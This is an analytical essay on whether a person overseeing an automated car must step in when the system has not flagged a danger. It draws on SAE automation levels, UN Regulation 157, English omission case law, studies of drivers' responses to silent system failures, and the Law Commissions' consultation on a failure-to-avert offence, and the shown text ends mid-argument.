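# The duty to intervene when an automated system has not flagged a danger

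## Who is in charge, and what it means for a danger to go unflagged

The duty to intervene is the obligation, if there is one, of a person overseeing an automated system to step in when they notice a danger the system has not flagged. The problem comes up wherever people supervise automated systems, such as in cockpits and hospitals, but lawmakers have faced it most directly with automated cars.

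Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. A van is standing still in the same lane, 120 metres ahead, and the car begins to slow gently. The woman in the driving seat looks up from a film on the dashboard screen, sees the van, and thinks the car will not stop in time at this rate. The car does not sound a chime or vibrate her seat to warn her. She can brake or steer at any time, and she has perhaps two seconds to decide.

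A danger is unflagged when the human perceives it, or could perceive it, and the system has issued no alert about it. What a driver ought to do when she faces one depends first on the kind of system she is using, because cars that look much the same from the driving seat leave the driver very different jobs.

### What the person in the seat is there to do

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineers' association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE jointly published a technically equivalent text under the same title, also in 2021, and ISO has since marked it for revision. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for the woman and the van.

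At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it does only part of the work of noticing other road users and reacting to them. A supervising human does the rest, and must watch the system continuously while it is on and correct it when it goes wrong. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Level of Driving Automation*, reproduces SAE's table of roles, in which the Level 2 driver takes over the whole driving task whenever "required or desired". So a supervising human needs neither an alert nor a particular reason to take control.

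A Level 3 system does all of the driving, including watching the road, within the conditions its makers designed it for. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, a person using a Level 3 feature has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the feature, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". A plainer term is "take-over human", meaning someone who need not watch the system but must be ready to take control, usually when an alert sounds. The definition includes "usually" partly because SAE also expects this person to notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre. A standards glossary entry, Standardland's *Level 3 ADS*, is looser still. It lists a request from the system, a system failure "or other reasons" as grounds on which the user can intervene. It does not specify the other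 reasons, and its wording permits intervention without requiring it.

At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, so safety does not depend on anyone being ready to take over. Some Level 4 cars may let an occupant do so, but under the ISO and SAE taxonomy designers may disallow it to reduce crash risk, which suggests that human intervention is not always an improvement. Regulation is starting to cover cars that have nobody to take over. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

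A level describes the role designers intend for a person, and people do not always fill it. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. The level also applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same person can be a supervising human on a country road and a take-over human on the motorway during one trip.

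Technically, a very good Level 2 system and a modest Level 3 system may be hard to tell apart. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), argued that the law nevertheless needs a sharp line, since "humans either pay attention or they do not". Once someone has told a person that they may look away, nobody can fairly hold them accountable for failing to notice a problem. (British law has its own name, the user-in-charge, for a person who is in position to control a self-driving vehicle and is not controlling it.)

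The division between drivers who must monitor the system permanently and drivers who need not is older than SAE's levels. It appears in a table dated September 2010 in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. For systems that need no monitoring, the table assumes that "All system limits are recognised by the system." If that were true, the woman in the car would have little to worry about, because the system would alert her to anything beyond its powers. Though useful for classifying systems, this assumption is a poor one to rely on when a van is standing in the lane. As the Law Commissions observed, even the most sophisticated system will sometimes fail.

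### Alerts, limits and the car's own fallback

Each Level 3 system is designed only for certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. The technical term for these limits is the operational design domain. The Law Commissions gave the examples of a motorway, daylight, a speed under 60 km/h and the absence of snow. When the motorway ends or snow begins to fall, the system will usually have to hand over to a human or stop.

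An automated driving system hands over control by issuing a transition demand, an alert that tells the human to take over within a set period. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, divides the events that lead to a transition demand into two kinds. Planned events, such as reaching the driver's exit, are known in advance. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. According to the Law Commissions, the regulation requires a period of at least ten seconds, but they found no agreed figure for how long a person needs to become aware of the traffic again. They wanted regulators to require enough time, and a signal that can be felt as well as seen and heard, so that a deaf user who is looking elsewhere will not miss it.

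If nobody responds, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre (the UN text has "minimum"), a procedure for reducing the danger when it cannot continue. After a severe failure it may do this without waiting for a human to respond. The car may still stop in an exposed place. The ISO and SAE taxonomy counts a stop in the car's own path as a minimal risk condition, as well as a stop on the shoulder, and a Level 3 system may be able to reach the shoulder only where a clear one exists. The Law Commissions would have accepted, as a bare minimum, a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing. They thought that always requiring a stop outside the traffic would hold the system to a higher standard than a human driver on a motorway where the hard shoulder has become a traffic lane.

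None of this helps much with the van, which is 120 metres away, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. The UN regulation has a separate category for dangers this close, "imminent collision risk", which applies when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. The system then performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and the definition of that manoeuvre does not mention handing over to the driver.

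The boundary depends on stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With *a* at 5 m/s², that is about 77 metres at 100 km/h and 130 metres at 130 km/h. A stationary obstacle nearer than that is an imminent collision risk, and a car holding 100 km/h would reach it in under three seconds. So a load that falls from a lorry far ahead calls for a transition demand, while the same load falling close by calls for hard braking at once. In the second case the person in the seat may hear nothing beforehand, which is not in itself a sign of a fault.

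The regulation also lets the driver override the system at any time. It requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, and leaves the rules on how drivers must behave to other law. The woman can therefore brake, but the regulation does not settle whether she must.

### Two ways for the human to be wrong

There are four cases, depending on whether the system would have dealt with the danger and whether the human takes over.

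| | The system would have coped | The system would not have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **The human leaves it in control** | No error | Missed intervention, if taking over would have prevented harm |
| **The human takes over** | Needless intervention | Justified intervention |

A human has missed an intervention only if the system failed and the human could have prevented the harm by taking over. If the woman looks up half a second before the impact, the system has failed badly, but she has not missed an intervention, because it is too late for her to prevent the harm. Whether she should have looked up sooner is a separate question, and the answer is different for a supervising human and a take-over human.

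A needless intervention happens when the human overrides a system that would have handled the situation at least as well. Often it does no damage, and the car just stops a few metres earlier. But swerving into the next lane, or braking fully with a lorry close behind, can cause a crash that the system would have avoided. People who responded to the Law Commissions' consultation worried that users would intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. The Commissions recommended safeguards against unwitting take-overs. For example, the car might check that the person is looking at the road, or ignore a nudge of the steering wheel below some threshold. These safeguards do little to stop a person who is watching the road and wrongly decides that the car has made a mistake.

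The two errors also leave different evidence. A missed intervention ends in harm, which people investigate. A needless one usually ends with a stationary car, and showing whether the car would have stopped anyway takes a record of what the system was doing. The Law Commissions cited a study for the British Standards Institute which recommended that automated vehicles log what the system detected, how it classified each object and what movements it predicted. No rule required such a log when the Commissions wrote in 2022.

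### Why no alert came

The same kind of log would show why the car gave no alert. The ISO and SAE taxonomy describes part of driving as a sequence in which the driver, human or machine, detects an object, recognises and classifies it, prepares a response and carries it out. The reason for a missing alert can depend on how far the system got in that sequence.

The system may not have detected the danger. Its sensors have a limited range, and even well within that range, dirt, glare or an object's odd shape can prevent detection. The car then continues as before. In this case the human has information that the system lacks, so the case for taking over is about as strong as it can be.

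The system may instead have detected the object and classified it as harmless. For example, it may have classified something in the lane as a plastic bag, or predicted that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait. The car carries on as before, so the person in the seat can't distinguish this from a failure to detect. It calls for a different judgement, though, because the system has also detected the object but assessed it differently from the human, and the system's assessment is sometimes correct.

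The remaining possibility is that the system has detected the danger, classified it correctly and is already responding, but gives no alert because it was not designed to give one in this situation.

The woman's car seems to be in this position, since it is slowing down, and a response already under way is the hardest thing to judge from the seat. Suppose the car is braking at 2 m/s². At that rate it needs 193 metres to stop and has only 120, so she has good reason to be alarmed. But the system may brake gently for two seconds and then harder. After two seconds the car is down to about 86 km/h with 68 metres left, and braking at a little over 4 m/s² from there will stop it just short of the van. That rate is still below the regulation's mark for an imminent collision. If the gentle braking lasts one second longer, the rate needed passes 5 m/s² and the margin is shrinking fast. During the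 first two seconds, she cannot feel whether the response will work or fail, because that depends on braking that has not happened yet.

Slowing down is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the system may be responding to a car drifting over from the next lane and not have detected the van at all.

It may also be risky for her to brake harder as a precaution. The UN regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, so the system may have started braking gently because a lorry is close behind. If there is no lorry, braking harder does almost no harm, but she has not had time to look and has to guess.

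What a human can infer from the absence of an alert depends on her role. A Level 2 system does only part of the monitoring, so a supervising human can infer very little; she is there to do the rest. A take-over human was free to watch a film because an alert was supposed to come if she had to take over. If she happens to look up and disagrees with what the car is doing, she is going beyond her role, perhaps rightly.

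Whether she does wrong by doing nothing, or by braking hard, depends on three questions. Does she have any duty to act on a danger that the system has not flagged? When does the system's choice count as wrong, if it was the safest option the system could compute from the data it had? And should a court judge her by what she knew or believed (a subjective standard), or by what a reasonable person in her position would have known or done (an objective standard)?

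## What could ground a duty to intervene, and whether people can fulfil it

Most people would say that the woman who has seen the van ought to brake. Spelled out, the argument for that has four premises:

1. She knows of a serious danger.
2. She has the power to avert it.
3. She has accepted a role that makes her responsible for what the car does.
4. She can act without making things worse.

If all four hold, she must act. If any one is missing, the conclusion becomes doubtful. Someone who has not seen the van is at most at fault for not looking. A passenger in the back has no brake and can only shout, and a pedestrian on a bridge over the motorway has no role. A driver with a lorry close behind her may, by braking, cause a worse crash than the one she fears.

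The premise about knowledge is harder to satisfy than it looks. The woman can see the van, but she also needs to know that the car will hit it unless she takes over, and she cannot tell this while the car is braking gently.

A rough calculation helps with the premise about not making things worse. Let *p* be the probability that the system would fail, *H* the harm that taking over would then prevent, and *C* the harm that a needless intervention would cause. On average, taking over does more good than harm if

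*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

On an empty road, braking needlessly does almost no harm, so *C* is close to zero and the slightest doubt justifies braking. If she would have to swerve into a busy lane, *C* may be as large as *H*, and she should swerve only if she thinks the car is more likely to fail than not. The people who told the Law Commissions that they feared harmful interventions were presumably thinking of cases where *C* is large.

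Her alarm is also weaker evidence of failure than she might think, and it gets weaker as cars improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mishandles 1 hazard in 100, and that an attentive person feels alarmed at 90% of the hazards it would mishandle and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 hazards, she is alarmed at 9 that the system would have mishandled and 99 that it would have handled, so about one in twelve of her alarms is correct. If the system mishandles only 1 hazard in 1,000 and she is just as perceptive, less than one in a hundred is correct. She should still brake when braking would do little harm, but a duty to take over whenever one feels alarmed would mostly produce needless interventions.

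### Why a bystander may do nothing

The premise about her role matters because English criminal law imposes no general duty to rescue. Someone who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond commits no offence, even if we think he acted very badly.

A duty to act takes up people's time and may put them at risk, while a prohibition leaves them free to do anything else. If forty people on a beach fail to help a swimmer, it is hard to say which of them to prosecute. It is also hard to say where the duty would end. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in 1837, imagined a surgeon who refuses to travel from Calcutta to Meerut for an operation that only he can perform. Macaulay did not want to treat the surgeon as a killer, and proposed to punish harmful omissions only where some other rule already required the person to act.

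English courts have similarly found special duties. Parents must protect their children. A person who creates a danger must deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Paid work can also create a duty. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at a level crossing went to lunch and left the gate open, and a train killed a man crossing in a hay cart. The gatekeeper argued that he owed his duty only to the railway company, but the court convicted him of manslaughter.

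Some countries punish bystanders who fail to help. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code, for example, makes it an offence not to help in an accident when help is necessary and one can reasonably be expected to give it. But the heavier liability for a resulting death or injury falls only on people who had a special legal responsibility to prevent it.

Pittwood's job was to stand between a machine and the public, which is similar to the woman's position in the car. But unlike her, he had agreed to watch. If she has a special duty, it more likely comes from her control over the car.

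### The owner and the driving supervisor

In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), Du Cros and a Miss Godwin were in the front of his car when one of them drove it at a speed dangerous to the public. The witnesses disagreed about which of them was driving, but the court decided that Du Cros was guilty either way. If Miss Godwin was driving, he was beside her, had the right to control the car, and could and should have stopped her. By doing nothing, he aided and abetted her offence.

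In *Rubie v Faulkner* (1940), a learner driver pulled well over to the wrong side of the road to overtake on a bend. The supervisor could see what was about to happen but neither spoke nor touched the wheel. The regulations required learners to have a supervisor, and the court inferred that supervisors must do whatever can reasonably be expected of them to stop the learner driving dangerously. It upheld the supervisor's conviction for aiding and abetting careless driving.

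Du Cros had a duty to intervene because he owned the car and could give orders about it, while Rubie had one because the law required him to be in the seat for that purpose. Neither man had touched the controls. A later case, *R v Webster* (2006), limits the duty. It concerned an owner who had let a man drive his car after drinking, and the Court of Appeal held that a passenger's failure to intervene counts against him only if he had an opportunity to do so. A few seconds of sudden bad driving might not provide one.

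These cases give a reason to think the woman has a duty, but they don't establish an offence to charge her with. The courts convicted both men as accomplices, and an accomplice must assist somebody else's crime. Unlike a learner who drives carelessly, a car cannot commit an offence, so the woman has no crime to aid and abet. This problem does not arise for a supervising human, who is legally the driver and is responsible for her own driving. For a take-over human or a user-in-charge, a legislature would have to create the duty, and probably the offence as well.

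### How far a car resembles a learner

The comparison with the learner is more tempting, since Rubie's job sounds so much like overseeing an automated car. It holds up well in one respect, because both people have agreed to sit where they can reach the controls, and other road users have no one else to rely on if the learner or the automated system makes a mistake.

But a learner is much easier to understand than an automated car. The supervisor can see whether she has looked in the mirror, notice her hesitating, or ask whether she has seen the van. He has made most of her mistakes himself and can recognise them as they begin. If he is unsure, he can say "slow down" before he reaches for the controls. The woman in the automated car can observe only the car's displays and movements, which may not reveal whether it has detected the van.

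The law puts an experienced driver beside a learner because the learner cannot yet drive well enough alone, so when they disagree the supervisor is usually right. By contrast, a regulator approves a Level 3 system because it is supposed to drive well enough without supervision. Rubie also had plenty of practice at intervening, because learners often make mistakes, whereas the user of a good automated system may go months without needing to correct it.

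So the analogy fits a supervising human fairly well. For a take-over human, it supports a narrower duty to act when the failure is so plain that she does not have to guess what the car is about to do. If the car is drifting across the central line towards an oncoming bus, she is in much the same position as Rubie.

### Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on ability

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin disputed the premise about power in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They worried that heavy liability for manufacturers might delay cars that would save lives, and asked whether users could be held responsible instead.

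One option is to give the user of a self-driving car a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accepted such a duty for as long as intervention prevents accidents, which it may during a transitional period. But they doubted that people can stay attentive for hours while the car drives itself, or can predict the rare cases in which it will fail. If a user had no real chance of foreseeing and preventing a crash, blaming her amounts to blaming her for bad luck, since thousands of others paid just as little attention in identical cars and arrived safely. A duty to watch would also remove much of the technology's benefit, especially for people who cannot drive. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed instead that all users share responsibility for the risk they jointly create, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

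One reply is that people's ability to intervene depends partly on their earlier choices. A woman absorbed in a film can't foresee much, but she chose to watch it. This reply works against a supervising human, who promised to keep watch, but it is weak against a take-over human, because someone in authority told her she could watch the film.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm objected to considering the car and its user in isolation, because an automated car works under the direction of people. He proposed assigning responsibility by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, and who can monitor and update its software. By these criteria, responsibility falls largely on the driver when the driver supervises the car, and shifts towards the company when the car is more independent. This weakens Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's case for holding users responsible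 as a group, but Nyholm agrees with them that responsibility should follow real control.

Writers on "meaningful human control" make a similar argument and use it to place a demand on designers. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that a system is under such control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and if responsibility for that behaviour can be traced to at least one person. That person must be aware of the responsibility, and people must also have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. On this view, if users cannot intervene effectively, the designers have more work to do.

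The original argument also has a gap. It shows that a general duty to foresee failures would be unfair to users who cannot foresee them. But the woman has looked up and seen the van, so the fact that users in general cannot foresee failures does not obviously excuse her. She could be given a duty that applies only once she has noticed something, but this has the awkward result that a person who never looks up is safer from prosecution than one who does. Even the woman may have noticed only the van, without being able to tell whether the car will stop.

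The strength of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument therefore depends on how often people notice a danger the car has not flagged, recognise that the car will not deal with it, and then do something useful.

### When no alert comes

Most research on taking over does not show whether people can do so without a request from the system, because of how researchers measure it. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, the accepted definition of take-over time runs from the start of the system's request until the person starts driving, so it cannot be measured without a request. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which people responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands, and when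 the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. These findings are useful for designing a transition demand but provide little evidence about what happens without one.

The German testing company DEKRA and the Dresden University of Technology studied missing alerts on a test track. DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) reports that 36 people rode in a prototype car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself at up to 50 km/h. They did not know the purpose of the experiment. A safety driver rode along. After several uneventful laps, an experimenter in the back pressed a button at set points to trigger four events. One was a false alarm. In the other three, the car gave no alert when it drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved suddenly to avoid an obstacle that was not there. Some participants only had to watch and intervene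 if they thought it necessary. The others had a visually demanding task on a fixed tablet.

Everyone took over successfully after the false alarm. After the silent failures, between 24% and 61% of the people who were only watching failed to make the right manoeuvre in time, depending on the event, compared with 58% to 89% of those with the tablet. DEKRA writes that unsuccessful take-overs roughly doubled in every scenario, while TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) reports that successful ones fell to about half. DEKRA's description cannot be right for the stop sign, because more than 60% of the watching group failed there and that rate could not double.

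The results for the watching group are more troubling because these people were doing what the law expects of a supervising human. They did worst at the stop sign and best, it seems, when the car swerved. People can feel a swerve, but when a car fails to slow for a stop line, it keeps moving smoothly and they have to notice that something has not happened. The sample was small, so if the groups were about equal, one person more or less shifts a result by five or six percentage points, but the broad pattern is large enough to hold despite this.

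An alert seems to make up for a good deal of distraction. *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020) reports experiments in which the system asked drivers to take over. Doing other tasks measurably changed the drivers' state but did not affect how well they took over, whereas the traffic situation had a large effect. In the Dresden experiment, which gave no alert, the tablet had an effect in every scenario. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a loud chime would draw someone's attention away from a film and a silent error would not.

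More recent work gives a somewhat better picture of people who expect trouble. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and exposed each to six silent failures. All had used or knew about driver assistance, and had practised one such failure beforehand. In three events, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, and the driver had to infer the risk from the surroundings.

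The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events that Wang and colleagues analysed, or about 15%. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden. They also had about 0.6 seconds less lead time at night, and about one second less when the hazard was hidden than when it was visible. These drivers did much better than the ones in Dresden, but they knew what was coming and the standard was lower. Any brake or steering input above a set threshold counted as a take-over if it came in time. The simulator then paused, so the study could not show whether the manoeuvre would have worked.

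### Seeing the danger and trusting the car

Some of the people who failed in these experiments presumably did not see the problem, but others can see it and still do nothing. Psychologists call the tendency to lean too heavily on an automated aid "automation bias". It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook things the aid has not pointed out. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) found that people with a mostly reliable aid missed events that people without an aid caught.

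*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence for cars, from three test-track experiments. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees who did not develop automation, sat in a car that steered itself and followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The car drove almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag came briefly into view from a bend, 14 seconds before the participants would reach it. The lead vehicle later swerved aside and revealed the object again, about three seconds ahead.

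In the first experiment the car braked by itself. In the other two it did not brake and gave no warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Having their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers whom the car regularly reminded to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 it reminded only to look at the road.

Drivers explained why in interviews. One had been about to steer but held back because he thought the car would avoid the bag. Others said they trusted the car, or realised too late that it was not going to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash. The drivers had some reason to trust the car, since it had driven well for thirty minutes, so they could see a van without knowing that the car would hit it.

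The abstract's description of these drivers as crashing with their eyes on the object needs a small qualification, because inattention played some part. In the last experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away during the final five seconds, against 7% of those who did not crash. Several also said they had not noticed the object before the lead vehicle moved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it. The setting was also artificial. Staff rode in the car, there was no other traffic, and a few participants reasoned that hitting a test object would probably not be dangerous.

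An older simulator study suggests that the effect is not limited to test tracks. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers travel at 120 km/h and prompted them to start watching the road, without asking them to take over. Two seconds later, a person walked into the lane or a trailer-mounted compressor rolled into it, leaving four seconds before a collision. Drivers who watched with their hands off the wheel did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for those with their hands on it. Some had expected the automation to handle the situation. Everyone in a comparison group driving manually reacted.

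That last result matters for the argument because a driver using automation has to judge whether the system is about to brake before she can act, which a driver in full control does not have to do. She makes that judgment in the same few seconds in which she would otherwise be braking.

### Taking over late, badly or for no good reason

People who do act may still act too late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, and with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. In the study by Gold and colleagues, some manual drivers also moved away from the person at the roadside before he stepped out. Once the danger had appeared, manual drivers took 1.7 seconds on average to react, and drivers using automation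 took 2.1. The drivers using automation also braked and steered closer to the limit of the tyres' grip.

At 120 km/h, a car covers about 13 metres in 0.4 seconds. Drivers also don't regain full awareness as soon as they look at the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers' visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to normal after a take-over. Radlmayr found large differences between individuals in how quickly they took over and how they braked, which makes it hard to say what an ordinary person would do. In an extreme case, one of Victor and colleagues' participants had fallen asleep by the time the obstacle appeared and, when asked afterwards to press the brake, pressed the accelerator.

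People also take over when nothing is wrong. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (Karakaya, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Munich, comprises four studies of what happens when an automated car reaches a limit and begins to bring itself to a safe stop. Drivers often preferred different manoeuvres from the ones the cars carried out, and Karakaya concluded that this mismatch was the main reason they intervened. These were not silent failures, so the thesis cannot show how often people misjudge an unflagged danger. It does show that drivers can disagree with a car's manoeuvre without having detected a fault. A driver who would rather change lanes than stop may well think of her preference as a judgement about safety.

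Even experts take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested a simulated Level 3 system in real traffic jams with eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners. The assessors sat at a mock driving position in the rear of the car while a hidden professional drove. They knew beforehand that the system was simulated. They took control 43 times without a transition demand, often to keep up with traffic or to close a gap that they thought would annoy other drivers. In some sessions the experimenters had encouraged this by letting large gaps develop.

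The assessors had been told that they need not watch the road, but they mostly watched it anyway. One of them attributed this to his profession. Such people would make ideal supervisors, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues treat their behaviour as the standard that a driving test might aim for, but a court should not expect it of a commuter. The assessors were also talking aloud about their driving throughout, which must have helped to keep them alert.

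### Which of these failures a legal duty could change

A legal duty works by changing what people decide to do, so it can help most where the failure begins with a decision, such as the decision to pick up a tablet. In the Dresden experiment, the people without a tablet did better in every scenario, and a supervising human who faces a penalty for looking away has a reason to leave hers alone. The same threat can do little for a take-over human, because she is allowed to look away. If the law withdrew that permission, she would become a supervising human.

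Victor and colleagues' experiments suggest how far instructions alone can go, because each gave stricter instructions than the last. In the first, participants were told only to supervise the car. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40. In the second, participants read a manual stressing their responsibility, and the car warned them when they looked away. No one looked away for over eight seconds, yet 5 of the 16 drivers (31%) hit the garbage bag. In the last, participants had half an hour of training on what the car could not do, including that it did not detect objects in the road. Still, 16 of 60 (27%) crashed, and the difference from the second experiment is well within chance.

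Rules and reminders can get people to look at the road, but it is much harder to get them to believe that the car in front of them is about to fail. These participants seem to have learned more from half an hour of smooth driving than from the classroom training. A statute would probably have less effect than that training, since few drivers will have read it and none will have spent half an hour on it the week before.

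A duty might still influence people who hesitate. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and three of the 16 who crashed in the third said they had realised early that they needed to act. A simple rule, such as "if in doubt, brake", could lead some of them to intervene. But it would also lead people to brake when they doubt a car that is coping, and such cases are much more common when systems are good. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on *C*. It probably is for gentle braking with nobody behind, but probably isn't for swerving.

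The threat of punishment won't make anyone react 0.4 seconds faster, but design might. George and colleagues had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic in a simulator. The drivers had been warned that the system might fail, and in every automated run the car steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting them. Drivers reacted faster and kept further from a collision when they and the car steered together through forces on the wheel than when control passed back and forth between them. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, since George and colleagues had to define the driver's response differently in the two arrangements, and they treat their results as preliminary. They also found, incidentally, that drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, which is a reason to be wary of relying on drivers' own reports of whether they felt in control.

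Displays can help drivers understand what an automated car is doing. Wang and colleagues projected information onto the windscreen, in some cases boxes around every detected object and in others the car's planned path. If a pedestrian has no box, the car has not detected them, which someone supervising a human driver would have to find out by asking. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation. The planned path mainly raised their trust in the car, although it failed in every test event. Neither display had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, though drivers with better awareness did so more often.

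## The British proposal to punish failure to avert a known risk

Prosecutors in Britain would struggle to find a charge against the woman if she saw the van and left a self-driving car to deal with it. In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether it should be a crime for a user-in-charge who is actually aware of a risk of serious injury to fail to take reasonable steps to avert it.

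The offence would have been an exception to the principle that a user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives itself. The Law Commissions at first reserved that term for people in cars that could come to a safe stop unaided. They might drive the car after leaving the motorway at a planned exit, or move it after it had stopped, but would never have to take over a moving car in a hurry. The question was whether they should bear some responsibility if they knew that somebody was about to be badly hurt.

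### The casualty and the shouting bystanders

The Law Commissions gave the example of a self-driving car edging forward through pedestrians without detecting a casualty lying on the ground in its path. Bystanders shout at the car to stop, and the person in the driving seat clearly understands the problem. The Law Commissions thought it would seem wrong for that person to do nothing.

They drew on the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who argued that punishing an omission may be justifiable where a life is in danger, the situation is urgent or the defendant has a special capacity to intervene. All three conditions are met here. The user-in-charge is sober, qualified to drive and within reach of the controls.

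The example supports a duty to intervene more strongly than most real cases would. The car is moving so slowly that stopping it does almost no harm. Bystanders alert the user to a danger she would otherwise miss while reading her messages. She also need not guess whether the car is about to brake harder, because it has shown no sign of detecting the person in front of it. The woman approaching the van has none of these advantages.

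The Law Commissions also mentioned cars that follow too closely, veer between lanes or straddle the white lines. These faults may last long enough for a person to be sure of them, but correcting them at speed takes more skill than stopping a car at walking pace.

The offence was narrow because it required actual awareness of the risk. A defendant could not avoid conviction just by denying that she had noticed the danger, since a jury may infer from the circumstances that she must have known. But if the jury believed her, they would have to acquit, however obvious the danger was. The Law Commissions worried that an argument about what she must have known could turn into one about what she should have known, and they listed this among the reasons against their own proposal.

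The wording did not settle how large the risk had to be. Suppose the woman thinks there is a one in ten chance that her car will hit the van. She is then aware of a risk of serious injury, so her guilt depends on which steps are reasonable. With a lorry close behind, it may be reasonable not to intervene. A jury would have to weigh the same considerations, with far more time than the two seconds she had.

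### How the respondents split

The Law Commissions published an analysis of the responses in June 2019. Of the 126 people and organisations that answered, 49 (39%) wanted the offence, 27 (21%) did not, and 50 gave some other answer.

Supporters of the proposed offence included groups representing pedestrians and cyclists, such as London Living Streets and Cycling Scotland. Transport for West Midlands expected it to deter dangerous behaviour. McLaren Applied Technologies saw little point in having a user-in-charge who was not obliged to avert a known risk, though a user-in-charge may also be needed to drive the rest of the way.

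The supporters disagreed about what the offence should be. The British Insurance Brokers' Association wanted to punish only reckless or deliberate failures to intervene, while others thought negligence should be enough. More than 86% of members of the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives wanted an offence, but they were divided over whether to judge the user by her own awareness or by an objective test.

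Suppose three people are in cars that are edging towards a casualty while bystanders shout. The first understands why they are shouting and does nothing. The second assumes that people are quarrelling on the pavement and does not look up. The third is wearing headphones and hears nothing. Only the first would be liable under a test of actual awareness. Under a negligence test, the second might be liable too, as would the third if a reasonable user would have stayed alert to sounds outside. A recklessness test adds little to the awareness test, at least in England, because since *R v G* (2003) the courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of a risk and took it unreasonably.

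Some respondents wanted to go much further and have users-in-charge monitor the car at all times. One compared a user-in-charge's duty of care to a commercial pilot's. Intelligent Transport Systems UK, an industry association, suggested placing the duty on any citizen who knows of the danger and can do something about it, which would amount to a general duty to rescue on the roads.

The 49 supporters had different versions of the offence in mind. Some versions would have made the user-in-charge a supervisor, which the Law Commissions were trying to avoid.

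### Whether a penalty would lead to better decisions

The most common objection was that the offence would encourage people to take over when they should not. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish advocates, said that people who are allowed to look away from the road will often have a poor understanding of what is happening on it. If the law threatens to punish them for not intervening, they will act on their own perception of risk, which may be wrong. The Crown Prosecution Service, which would have had to bring many of the cases, also raised this concern.

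By the earlier calculation, taking over is worthwhile on average when the chance of failure, *p*, exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm of a needless intervention and *H* the harm that a justified one prevents. Now suppose that the user also fears a punishment, *F*, if she leaves the car in control and it fails. She will tend to take over when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H* + *F*).

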